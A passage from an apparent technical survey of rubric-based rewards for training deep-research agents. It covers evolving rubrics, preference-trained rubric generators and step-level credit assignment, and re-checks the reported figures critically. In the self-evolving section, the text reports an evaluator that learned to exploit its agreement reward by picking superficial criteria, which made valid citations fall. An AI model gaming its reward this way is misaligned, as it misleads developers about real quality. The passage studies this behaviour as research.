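DEEPRUBRIC tested the value of the tree by keeping the training questions fixed and changing only the rubrics. Each policy trained for 75 steps.

| Source of the rubrics | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| Tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 |
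| Tree, not revised | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| Memory only | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Retrieved pages | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |

On average, rubrics written from retrieved pages did worse than rubrics written from memory, contrary to what the privileged-information argument predicts. Retrieval helped only on ResearchQA. This is possibly because searching with the whole question finds pages about a small part of the subject, and the generator then turns whatever they contain into requirements. General criteria leave the policy free to report something better than what those pages contain.

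Memory-only rubrics also did better than a reader might expect from the argument. They achieved nearly two-thirds of the full method's gain over the policy's average of 60.8 before reinforcement learning.

DEEPRUBRIC concludes that most of the gain comes from the tree. This is true compared with rubrics written from retrieved pages, where the unrevised tree accounts for 2.3 of the 3.8 points. Compared with rubrics written from memory, the tree adds 0.8 points and revision adds another 1.5. The reviser doesn't have to be a stronger model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost as well as GPT-5.1 when it revised rubrics from its own trees. The questions also came from the trees, which gives the tree rubrics an advantage they wouldn't have with real users' questions. With one result for each variant, a difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

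A more direct test compared how well the judge detects false statements with each kind of rubric. DEEPRUBRIC's trained agent wrote reports on 750 questions, and a second version of each report replaced three to five facts with plausible errors, such as a wrong date or a missing "not". Counting ties as half, the judge scored the original higher in 93.9% of pairs with tree rubrics and 86.8% with rubrics from retrieved pages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.2 to 8.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

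But the agent had learned to write reports that satisfy tree rubrics. Its reports probably contained more of the facts in those rubrics, so the substituted errors were more likely to affect a tree criterion. The test also can't detect errors in the source documents, because a report that repeats one counts as the correct version.

### Learning rubrics from human preferences

Lv and colleagues trained a rubric generator on people's choices between pairs of reports rather than on documents, which can show which facts are true but not which ones readers care about. They produced research questions automatically from a network of linked topics and had GPT-5 reword them to sound more natural. DeepSeek V3.1 and Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent, wrote the reports. Sixteen annotators with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs. At least three of them read each pair, and their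 majority vote became the label.

The generator sees only the question and writes a weighted rubric. A judge uses this rubric to score both reports, and the generator receives a reward made up of three parts:

reward = preference + quality + format

The preference part is +1 if the report that people chose scores higher under the rubric, and −1 otherwise. For the quality part, a language model reads the question and the rubric and grades the rubric from 0 to 4 for its logic, coverage and relevance. The format part is −1 if software cannot read the rubric, and 0 otherwise. A rubric with a quality grade of 2.0 gets a total of 3.0 if the report that people chose scores higher under it, while a rubric with a grade of 3.5 gets only 2.5 if the other report scores higher.

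Lv and colleagues tested the generator on about 565 pairs that they had not used for training.

| Method | Agreement with people's choice (%) |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 comparing the reports directly | 59.9 |
| Rubrics by GPT-5 | 60.8 |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-30B-A3B, without training | 58.5 |
| The same model after SFT on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with the quality part | 61.5 |
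| After reinforcement learning with the preference part | 64.8 |
| After reinforcement learning with the full reward | 65.7 |

Guessing would get 50%, so the general rubric was useless for this purpose. The trained generator agreed with people on about 28 more pairs than GPT-5's rubrics did. Most of its improvement came from the preference data, and adding the quality part changed the result by only about five pairs.

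Two annotators agreed with each other on 71.4% of comparisons, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, which makes 65.7% look close to the best possible. However, a model could exceed that limit because the labels are majority votes, and a model can agree with a majority more often than two individuals agree with each other.

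If three annotators vote independently and every pair is equally difficult, 71.4% agreement means each annotator chooses the more popular report about 83% of the time. A model that always chose that report would then match the majority on 92% of pairs. This upper limit falls to 71.4% only if annotators choose at random on 57% of pairs and always agree on the rest. The real limit is probably between 71.4% and 92%, so the generator may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

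The preferences also contain little information about factual accuracy. Reviewers and a language model had removed reports with obvious factual errors before the annotators saw them, and annotators were expected to spend only 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. A generator trained on their choices might learn that people want separate figures for bus passengers and drivers, but it wouldn't learn which figures are correct.

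The rubrics were still useful as rewards. Lv and colleagues trained Tongyi-DeepResearch with different rubrics, using the same multi-agent writing workflow, and tested it on DeepResearch Bench. It scored 49.3 with rubrics from the preference-trained generator and 43.4 with GPT-5's. The benchmark doesn't score factual accuracy separately, so rubrics that favor what readers like could raise the score without making the reports more accurate.

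### What experts contribute

Preferences show which report people chose but not why. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) also collected reasons, but for a narrower task in which the policy rewrites a user's question as a search query instead of writing a report.

Experts looked at about 100 rewritten queries and the passages each one found, and graded whether the passages answered the question. They explained their grades under four headings: whether the query kept the user's meaning, whether it named the important people, places or dates, whether it was specific enough, and whether it was well formed. Bansal and colleagues turned these explanations into a single rubric for all questions, weighting the four headings 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. A judge scores each heading from 0 to 2.

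Before training, they checked that the judge's scores ranked good and bad queries as the experts had. They describe the expert labels as held out, but the judge's prompt also included examples from the same 100 pairs. They don't give a figure for the agreement.

The reward combined the rubric with an automatic score for whether the search found a stored answer. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, a policy trained with the automatic score alone found an answer in the top three passages 71.9% of the time, the same rate as searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised this to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight.

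The rubric clearly helped, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from the experts. Bansal and colleagues didn't train a policy with a rubric written by a model alone, and a model could plausibly have come up with the same four headings. The questions also didn't require specialist knowledge. In finance, where Bansal and colleagues hope to use the method, an expert might know of a legal difference between two similar terms that a general model could miss. They warn that the experts' biases and blind spots can pass into the trained policy, because a small group's judgements become the reward for every query.

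## Rubrics that change during training

The rubrics described so far stay fixed throughout training, while the policy changes over hundreds or thousands of updates. Several recent methods instead keep adding criteria during training, based on the policy's current outputs.

### How a fixed rubric wears out

As a policy learns, the reports in a group all meet more of the same criteria, which then stop affecting the advantages. This can happen quickly. In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, the average reward with fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s (out of 100) within about 25 steps and stayed there. In *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write video scripts, all eight scripts in a group had at some point earned full credit on a growing share of the original criteria.

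A fixed rubric can also be too hard at first. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that strict criteria may give every early attempt the same low score, which leaves GRPO with just as little to learn from.

New faults are a separate problem because nobody can list them all in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that mentions this but then goes on to discuss the solubility of calcium carbonate, which is off topic, still gets full marks.

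In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model answers from documents it looks up. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the survey should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some of the responses contained Python code. When the rubric could change during training, it gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and such responses became rarer than with the fixed rubric. A rubric with only one criterion will miss a lot, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a full rubric would miss a fault like this.

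Chen and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that the criteria don't correlate with at all. This is a weak argument for changing the rubric, because a changing rubric is also a finite set of criteria at any given moment.

### How DR Tulu updates its criteria

DR Tulu keeps the criteria from its initial web search throughout training as *persistent criteria*. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' data, and for those questions Shao and colleagues used these rubrics instead of search-based criteria.

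Each time a question comes up in training, the process is as follows:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts.
2. The generator reads the question, the eight rollouts with their search results, and the existing criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or newly found facts, and negative ones penalise faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word.
3. The judge gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on the persistent criteria, the new ones and any that remain from earlier rounds. GRPO uses the resulting rewards to update the policy.
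4. Software calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores on each non-persistent criterion. It deletes the criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five of the others, choosing those with the highest values.

This gives the generator much more information than a single search. In the bus-lane example, if one of the eight rollouts finds the university study that the initial search missed, the generator can add a criterion requiring the corrected saving of one minute. However, the method never deletes persistent criteria, so the one requiring the city's figures stays. The correct report would then gain credit on the new criterion and lose it on the old one.

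Evolving rubrics also lag behind the policy. Each question has its own store of criteria, and the policy went through the training questions 14.5 times in 4,000 steps. A retained criterion therefore isn't used again for about 275 steps, by which time the policy has changed. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for search agents, avoids this delay by sharing one store across all questions and removing outdated criteria from it. But a shared criterion must suit many questions, so it can't require a particular figure.

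Shao and colleagues measured how specific the criteria were by the share that stated a fact the report should contain. This share was 22% for criteria written from memory, 56% for the initial search-based criteria and 52% for those added during training. A version of GPT-4o with web search found no errors in the facts added during training. It was instructed not to mark down claims it could not verify, so this result shows only that it found nothing to contradict them.

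### Which criteria survive

The table applies the deletion rule to invented scores for four reports on the bus lanes, with a limit of two criteria instead of five.

| Non-persistent criterion | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives separate figures for buses and cars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Deleted |
| Mentions roadworks that ended the same year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Deleted |
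| Explains why car journeys slowed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | Deleted |
| Gives the corrected saving of one minute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | Deleted |
| Has a heading for each group of travellers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Fault: copies passages word for word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Kept |

Deleting the two criteria with no variation does no harm at this step, but it may later. If the end of the roadworks explains part of the faster journeys, a report that eventually mentions it will get no reward for doing so. Deletion can also allow faults to return. Once the policy stops copying passages, scores on the criterion against copying have a standard deviation of zero, and the criterion is deleted. If the policy starts copying again, the generator has to detect the fault a second time.

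The rule also keeps the criterion about headings and deletes the one about the corrected saving, which matters far more to the user. For a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of reports that meet it. This is highest when exactly half of them do. In a group of eight, it is 0.50 if four reports meet the criterion but only 0.33 if one does. The rule therefore favours criteria of middling difficulty, and it tends to discard rare discoveries, which are often what makes a research report valuable.

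High variance can also come from noise. If a criterion is so vague that the judge's scores are effectively coin tosses, their standard deviation in a group of eight reports will average about 0.46, which is higher than the 0.43 for a criterion that exactly two of the eight clearly meet.

High variance shows where the current reports differ, not which criteria are important. That is still useful when every extra criterion requires more calls to the judge. The persistent criteria also offer some protection, because a criterion about a heading can't displace an important one among them.

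A more careful approach uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how difficult a question is from how well it distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this to rubric criteria, but its gains over ordinary GRPO were only 0.1 to 0.7 points on average.

### Tests of DR Tulu's rubrics

Shao and colleagues first compared three kinds of fixed rubric. They trained an early SFT model for 500 steps on questions about scientific literature. One kind, the general rubric, applied the same four criteria to every report: comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factuality and coherence.

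| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Memory only | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Initial search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The only meaningful gains were on ScholarQA-CS2. On the other three benchmarks, the policies trained with general and memory-only rubrics got worse. The policy trained with search-based rubrics gained 0.4 points on HealthBench, lost 1.7 on ResearchQA and stayed level on DeepResearch Bench. Searching before writing the rubric therefore seems to have helped more by preventing losses on these three benchmarks than by adding to the gain on ScholarQA-CS2.

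The rubrics may not explain all of the result on ScholarQA-CS2. The training questions resembled those in the benchmark, and half of the benchmark's score depends on citations. Shao and colleagues used a separate citation reward during the first 650 steps of their runs, so it was probably active throughout this comparison.

The search-based rubrics beat the memory-only ones by 1.2 points on average, whereas DEEPRUBRIC found rubrics from retrieved pages 1.5 points worse than memory-only ones. Differences this small are hard to interpret because scores vary between runs. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on 900 HealthBench questions, its scores on individual questions differed by 17.1 points on average. If those differences are independent, the overall score would typically shift by about 0.6 points between runs. The shift would be larger on a benchmark with 100 questions, and repeating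 the training would add more variation. The two studies therefore don't settle whether searching once before training improves a rubric.

In a longer experiment of 2,500 steps, removing the criteria added during training lowered the average score across ScholarQA-CS2, HealthBench and DeepResearch Bench by up to 2 points. The gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if fixed criteria become less useful over time.

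But the evolving version also had more criteria, and its generator had drawn on the results of many more searches. A fairer comparison would give the fixed version just as many criteria, written before training from an equally large set of search results. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 2 points came from changing the rubric during training rather than from having a better one.

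Shao and colleagues also trained a policy with random rewards. DR Tulu is based on Qwen3-8B, and an earlier paper by some of the same researchers found that Qwen models improved even when the reward was unrelated to quality. Both the fixed and the evolving rubrics did better than random rewards, so the gains depended on the judge's grades and not just on further training. This doesn't establish that the grades measured quality.

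### Replacing the GPT models

Shao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, as both judge and rubric generator to test whether the policy was simply learning from stronger OpenAI models. They trained each version for 1,000 steps.

| Model | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
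| With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-4.1 as generator | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| With Qwen3-8B as both | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |

The paper reports an SFT average of 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5. The gains are therefore 5.1 points with the GPT models and 3.9 with Qwen3-8B, not the reported 5.7 and 4.4.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't rely on a stronger model. The two versions are almost equal on ScholarQA-CS2, which supports this conclusion. But on the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 2.3 points with the GPT models and only 0.8 with Qwen3-8B.

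Three details complicate the comparison. The full rollouts did not fit in Qwen3-8B's context, so it wrote new criteria from the final reports alone, without the search results. Some of the difference may come from this missing information rather than weaker judgement. Shao and colleagues also mention Qwen3-8B writing only the criteria added during training, so the persistent criteria may still have come from an OpenAI model. The policy had also already learned from GPT-5's examples during SFT.

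### Criteria from pairs of answers

Rezaei and colleagues also add criteria during training, but they compare answers two at a time. One answer comes from the current policy and the other from a control model, which is the policy either before training or at the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. After eight comparisons, it merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. These supplement a rubric written by people and apply to only one update, whereas DR Tulu can keep a useful criterion for later.

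Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. In simplified form, their result is

error in the update ≤ (size of the policy's gradients) × (total weight of missing criteria)

If the missing criteria have a total weight of 4 and the generator finds one with a weight of 3, the maximum error falls by three-quarters. The actual error may fall by less, because the formula gives only an upper limit. The formula also assumes that the judge is always right and that every added criterion belongs to the true set.

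The limewater example shows how that last assumption can fail. Rezaei and colleagues present "This reaction is specific to CO2" as an addition the rubric should reward, but the claim is wrong because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The prompt tells o3-mini to base new criteria only on the two answers and not on its own knowledge, so o3-mini could easily turn a confidently stated mistake into a requirement. DR Tulu's generator can at least compare the reports with the retrieved pages.

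The new criteria can also take up much of the reward. In one published example, about making a chemical from glyoxal, the positive weights in the human rubric total 51. The comparisons add 13 criteria with a total weight of 43. Most of these are general, such as being concise or giving a clear procedure, and one repeats the human rubric's requirement that glyoxal be the starting material.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which answered without searching, in separate runs on everyday and expert questions. The table gives their results for the version of their method that compares each policy with the one from the previous step. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's, and the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

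| Training reward | Everyday questions, human rubrics | Expert questions, human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

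The first two columns use only human-written criteria, so the new criteria can't inflate those scores directly. Comparing pairs of answers raised the scores by about 2 points over human rubrics alone. Most of that improvement also appeared when o3-mini was given a single answer from the untrained policy, so the improvement didn't depend much on following the policy as it changed.

Pairwise comparison seems to matter more on AlpacaEval, but length accounts for much of the difference. Adding pairwise criteria to human rubrics raised the score by 8.6 points on the ordinary version and by 2.4 points after correcting for length. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs no judge, the gain was 1.9 points, or about four of its 198 questions.

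### One model as writer and evaluator

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, train the same model to write reports and to evaluate them. For each question, the model in its evaluator role selects and weights aspects of quality from a list. In its writer role, it then produces eight reports. The evaluator grades these, doing further searches if necessary, and the reward for each report is

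reward = validity × (1 + weighted sum of grades)

An invalid report gets no reward, however good its other grades are. GPT-5.2, as an outside controller, adjusts the evaluator's options every five steps.

Zhu and colleagues give the evaluator its own reward, which is the level of agreement among the conclusions of the eight reports minus a running average of past agreement. The evaluator thus learns to choose criteria that lead the writer to the same conclusion repeatedly. DR Tulu does nearly the opposite and keeps the criteria on which reports differ most.

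Agreement between reports is a poor measure of their correctness. If eight reports all repeat the city's outdated figure, they agree perfectly, but if one finds the university study, the evaluator's reward falls. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and use agreement only to make the evaluator more stable.

Even so, the evaluator learned to exploit it. When Zhu and colleagues stopped training the writer but kept training the evaluator, it chose superficial criteria that produced very similar reports, and the share of valid citations fell sharply. The full method was also sensitive to the number of reports per question. The reward hardly improved with three, and training collapsed with ten.

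The experiments tested two models in two existing research agents on DeepResearch Bench. DPO, one of the alternatives, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

| Model and agent | Before training | GRPO | DPO | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-deep-research | 27.0 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-deep-research | 31.9 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-researcher | 28.9 | 17.0 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
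| Qwen2.5-7B, gpt-researcher | 32.0 | 30.0 | 35.9 | 35.9 |

Joint training did much better than GRPO, but GRPO was a weak comparison because it made three of the four agents worse. Joint training's lead over DPO was about half a point or less in three of the four cases. Readability fell in all four. GPT-5.2 both guided the training and graded the final reports, so the evaluation was not independent.

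Zhu and colleagues justify the shared model by noting that language models that write better reports also tend to evaluate them better. More capable models are likely to be better at both tasks, so this correlation doesn't show that training a model on one task improves it at the other.

EvoRubrics trains a separate rubric generator alongside the policy. It rewards the generator for criteria that distinguish between responses, differ from one another and agree with human preferences. Human preferences give the generator a standard from outside the training loop, unlike agreement between a model's own reports.

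### Comparing rewards over time

Chen and colleagues object that when the rubric keeps changing, as it does in all these methods, a higher reward may reflect a different standard rather than a better policy. Rewards can also fall while the policy improves. For example, the average score for reports on one question might drop from 0.8 at step 100 to 0.6 at step 500 because the rubric became harder, even though the reports got better.

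This harms training less than it might seem, because GRPO never compares the 0.6 with the 0.8. But the developer compares them when deciding whether training is working, when to stop and which version to release.

The simplest solution is to regrade the reports with a fixed rubric. In DRACO, average rewards were 66.9% and 74.2% for two versions with changing rubrics, and 94.8% and 95.8% for two with fixed rubrics. Reports from DRACO's full method scored 91.3% when regraded with the fixed rubrics, so most of the apparent gap came from harder criteria. They still scored slightly lower than reports from policies trained on the fixed rubrics, so this test offers no evidence that changing the rubric improved the reports.

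Another solution is to keep part of the rubric fixed. Chen and colleagues recommend a stable core of criteria alongside others that change, and DR Tulu's persistent criteria serve as such a core. *AMARIS* (2026) combines permanent "anchor" criteria with adaptive ones and limits the total positive weight to 5, so adding criteria can't raise the maximum reward.

Keeping some criteria persistent makes rewards easier to compare, but the rewards still don't reliably measure quality. Shao and colleagues found that a policy trained without SFT earned higher rewards than one with SFT, even on the persistent criteria alone, yet did much worse on the benchmarks. During the main DR Tulu run, rewards dropped whenever the search service ran out of credit, while most benchmark scores kept improving.

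Fixed rubrics can also produce unstable rewards. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of images of people trying on clothes, the judge marked 11% of the criteria as failed at the start of training, 3% when the reward peaked and 19% at the end. The study concludes that the judge had become inconsistent in scoring images of similar quality, although worse images would also have raised the failure rate.

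A more serious concern is that a changing rubric may pull the policy in different directions, or adapt to the policy's quirks without getting closer to what users want. The changes can be extensive. *MetaRubric* revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training and 29.8% of those for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. According to Chen and colleagues, defining when such a revision is a real improvement is an open problem.

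RARE tested the effect of revising a rubric by splitting training into two branches from the same version of the policy when a rubric changed. One branch used the old rubric and the other used the new one, and both rubrics stayed fixed afterward. The branch with the new rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. This design isolates the effect of a revision much better than comparing two whole training runs, but the test covered only 20 training steps on writing video scripts, a task that requires no research.

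## Judging searches, outlines and drafts

Even a rubric that changes during training usually grades only the finished report. By then the policy may have made a dozen searches and page visits and written thousands of words, and GRPO gives all these steps the same advantage. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result.

### One grade for many steps

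Suppose a group contains two rollouts on the bus-lane question. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, which give advantages of +1 and −1.

| Step | Rollout A (reward 0.8) | Rollout B (reward 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Finds the city's evaluation | Finds a transport study |
| 2. Page visit | Gives the bus times | Gives the bus times and the car times |
| 3. Search | Repeats step 1 in other words | Looks for accident figures, which nobody has published |
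| 4. Report | States the bus times correctly | Swaps the bus times and the car times |
| Advantage of every step | +1 | −1 |

Training reinforces A's pointless second search as strongly as its useful page visit. It also discourages B's page visit because of a later mistake in B, even though that visit found more than any step in A. Over many groups these errors partly cancel out, since useful visits occur more often in good rollouts than in bad ones. But that requires many rollouts, and each one takes a lot of compute.

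### How Dr.Credit scores a search

*Dr.Credit* scores each search and page visit separately. It has no reference answer to measure progress against, so a judge assesses how much each result adds towards meeting the task's rubric, which comes from DEEPRUBRIC's data.

After a page visit, the judge scores the page on one criterion at a time, using the evidence from the page and a list of relevant points that earlier visits in the same rollout established. The page earns 0 if it adds nothing new, 0.2 for a partial clue and 0.5 for direct evidence on a central part of the criterion. The new points then go on the list. The visit's credit is the sum over all criteria, capped at 1. The judge receives the criteria's weights, but the sum doesn't use them.

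If the agent later visits a page that a search returned, the search receives the same credit as the visit. The judge also looks for useful facts in the short extracts shown for results the agent never opens, and each criterion these facts support adds 0.1 to the search's credit. The maximum is again 1.

Dr.Credit then converts each step's credit into a process advantage the way GRPO converts rewards, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both taken over all the searches and visits in the group. For each search or visit, it adds this process advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage. For the final report, it uses only the GRPO advantage.

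In the example, suppose A's page gives strong evidence for one criterion and B's for two, and the unopened results contain nothing useful. The mean credit is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.41.

| Step | Credit in A | Total advantage in A | Credit in B | Total advantage in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0.5 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +0.22 |
| 2. Page visit | 0.5 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +0.22 |
| 3. Search | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | −2.22 |
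| 4. Report | None | +1.00 | None | −1.00 |

Training now discourages A's repeated search and slightly encourages B's useful visit. (Dr.Credit calculates the standard deviation of the report rewards slightly differently, but the difference matters little with eight rollouts.) B's search for accident figures gets the lowest advantage, even though a careful researcher might well have made that search.

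### Comparison with GRPO

*Dr.Credit* compares its method with GRPO, starting both from the same SFT version of Qwen3-8B. Both runs used the same 7,149 questions, the same reward for the report and 200 training steps.

| Training | DEEPRUBRIC, held-out questions | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.3 | 69.2 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 52.4 |
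| GRPO | 67.4 | 75.4 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Dr.Credit | 70.6 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 61.7 |

This is a clean comparison, and the improvement of 3.5 points is large compared with the 5.8 points GRPO gained over SFT. A Qwen model graded the training outputs, while DeepSeek and Gemini models graded the last three benchmarks, so the gain doesn't depend on the training judge's grading. However, each method has only one result.

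The budgets allowed the same number of training steps, but Dr.Credit needed about 29 extra judgements per rollout. Its run still took 64 hours instead of 75, because its rollouts became shorter and much of the judging happened while other rollouts were under way. Those hours don't include computing on the separate machines and services that ran the judge.

The list of established points was essential, because most of the benefit of process credit came from rewarding pages that gave the agent new information. On the first three benchmarks in the table, removing process credit altogether lowered the average by 3.5 points, and keeping it but ignoring earlier evidence lowered the average by 3.0. Rewarding pages for relevance alone therefore added only about half a point.

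Crediting searches also helped. The average over all four benchmarks was 59.7 when only page visits earned credit, 60.4 when searches shared the credit for the pages they led to, and 61.7 when extracts from unopened results also counted. Passing part of each step's process advantage back to all earlier steps lowered the average to 59.9, perhaps because it again rewarded steps that merely came before a useful one.

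The trained agent also needed fewer steps. With a limit of eight searches and visits, its reports scored 67.7 on the held-out questions. The GRPO agent's best score was 66.4, with a limit of twelve.

### Rubrics for planning, feedback and memory

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides each rollout into four stages called Plan, Research, Review and Answer. In the Plan stage, the policy writes its own rubric before it searches. On the bus lanes, the rubric might list the figures it needs, the comparison it should make and mistakes to avoid. After each search, the policy checks its evidence against the rubric and can revise the rubric. In the Review stage, it matches the evidence to the rubric and outlines the report.

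The policy's rubric guides its work but doesn't determine its grade. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, compares eight rollouts on the same question and writes separate criteria for each stage, much as DR Tulu's generator does for finished reports. It then grades every rollout on those criteria. A stage's reward combines its own grade with the grades of the stages that follow:

Plan reward = Plan + 0.4 × Research + 0.6 × Review + 0.8 × Answer

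Suppose one rollout has grades of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for the four stages, and another has 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their Plan rewards are 1.72 and 1.64. GRPO compares each stage only with the same stage in other rollouts, so training favours the first rollout's plan and the second rollout's report. RubricEM can therefore distinguish good research from bad writing, but it gives every search within a stage the same advantage, so it can't single out one wasted search the way Dr.Credit can.

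For memory, the same model reads a finished rollout and writes eight candidate sets of lessons for future attempts. The judge grades each set for accurate diagnosis (40%), specific advice (30%) and usefulness for other questions (30%). Training uses all eight grades, and the best valid set is stored. The policy receives these lessons when it is given a similar question, or when the same question returns three steps later.

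| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, SFT | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| DR Tulu, after 1,900 steps | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| RubricEM, SFT | 39.0 | 71.8 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 49.2 |
| RubricEM, after 1,400 steps | 49.3 | 74.5 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 55.5 |

RubricEM finished 1.9 points ahead of DR Tulu, but it was already 3.2 points ahead after SFT. It also learned from a different teacher and used a search service that Li and colleagues consider stronger. The final scores are therefore weak evidence about whether grading by stage works better than grading the report alone.

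A controlled experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative. They trained four versions of the same SFT model for 600 steps and tested each on 100 questions per benchmark. One version used rewards for the final answer only, one added stage rewards, one added lessons, and one added both. Each addition raised the average score, and the combination did best. The models couldn't use the stored lessons during testing, so the gains came from changes to the policy. However, the versions with lessons also used more compute, which went into writing, grading and training on the lessons.

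The four-stage format helped even without rewards for each stage. Li and colleagues trained a model without the format for 600 steps, rewarding only the final answer, and its gains were small and unstable. The same training worked better for a model that had learned the format. Some of RubricEM's advantage may therefore come from making the policy plan and check its work, regardless of what the judge grades.

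### Outlines and drafts

Agents that write in several passes raise the same problem, because a good report may depend on an early outline or on a decision to expand one section. Lv and colleagues trained one model to play several roles. It keeps a memory, a plan and a draft, and updates them as it reads search results in small portions. The reward they describe is a rubric grade for the report, with no separate grade for the memory or the plan.

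Under this reward, the multi-pass workflow raised Tongyi-DeepResearch from 41.8 to 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, so a staged workflow can improve without a separate grade for each stage. An ordinary loop of searching followed by writing went from 40.5 to 45.2 with the same rubric generator. But the trained multi-pass agent made 39 tool calls per question and the ordinary one made 8, so doing more research could account for much of the difference.

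In *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), the AgentCPM Team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to revise its outline as it writes. The agent starts with a few section titles, then runs searches for each section and drafts it. Next, it reads the whole draft, chooses a section that lacks depth, divides it into subsections and writthose. It repeats this process until it decides to stop, for at most 12 rounds.

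After SFT, training first rewards individual skills, partly by comparison with a teacher model's work, and then rewards the finished report. For searches in the first phase, a program measures the overlap between the documents found and a set of reference documents. This avoids relying on a judge, but an equally good source outside the set gets no reward.

It was hard to teach the agent when to stop because the teacher models stopped at arbitrary points. The AgentCPM Team made the teacher keep expanding its report well past a sensible length, scored every draft, and labelled the highest-scoring one as the right place to stop. If the scoring favoured longer drafts, the agent would learn to stop too late.

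The table compares what each method grades. A dash means that the step has no grade of its own.

| Method | Plan or outline | Searches | Drafts and review | Finished report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr.Credit* | – | New evidence for each criterion | – | Rubric, citations, format, length and number of searches |
| RubricEM | Understanding of the task, quality of the plan | Choice of queries, response to evidence, when to stop | Honesty about gaps, plan for writing | Rubric |
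| Lv and colleagues | – | – | – | Rubric |
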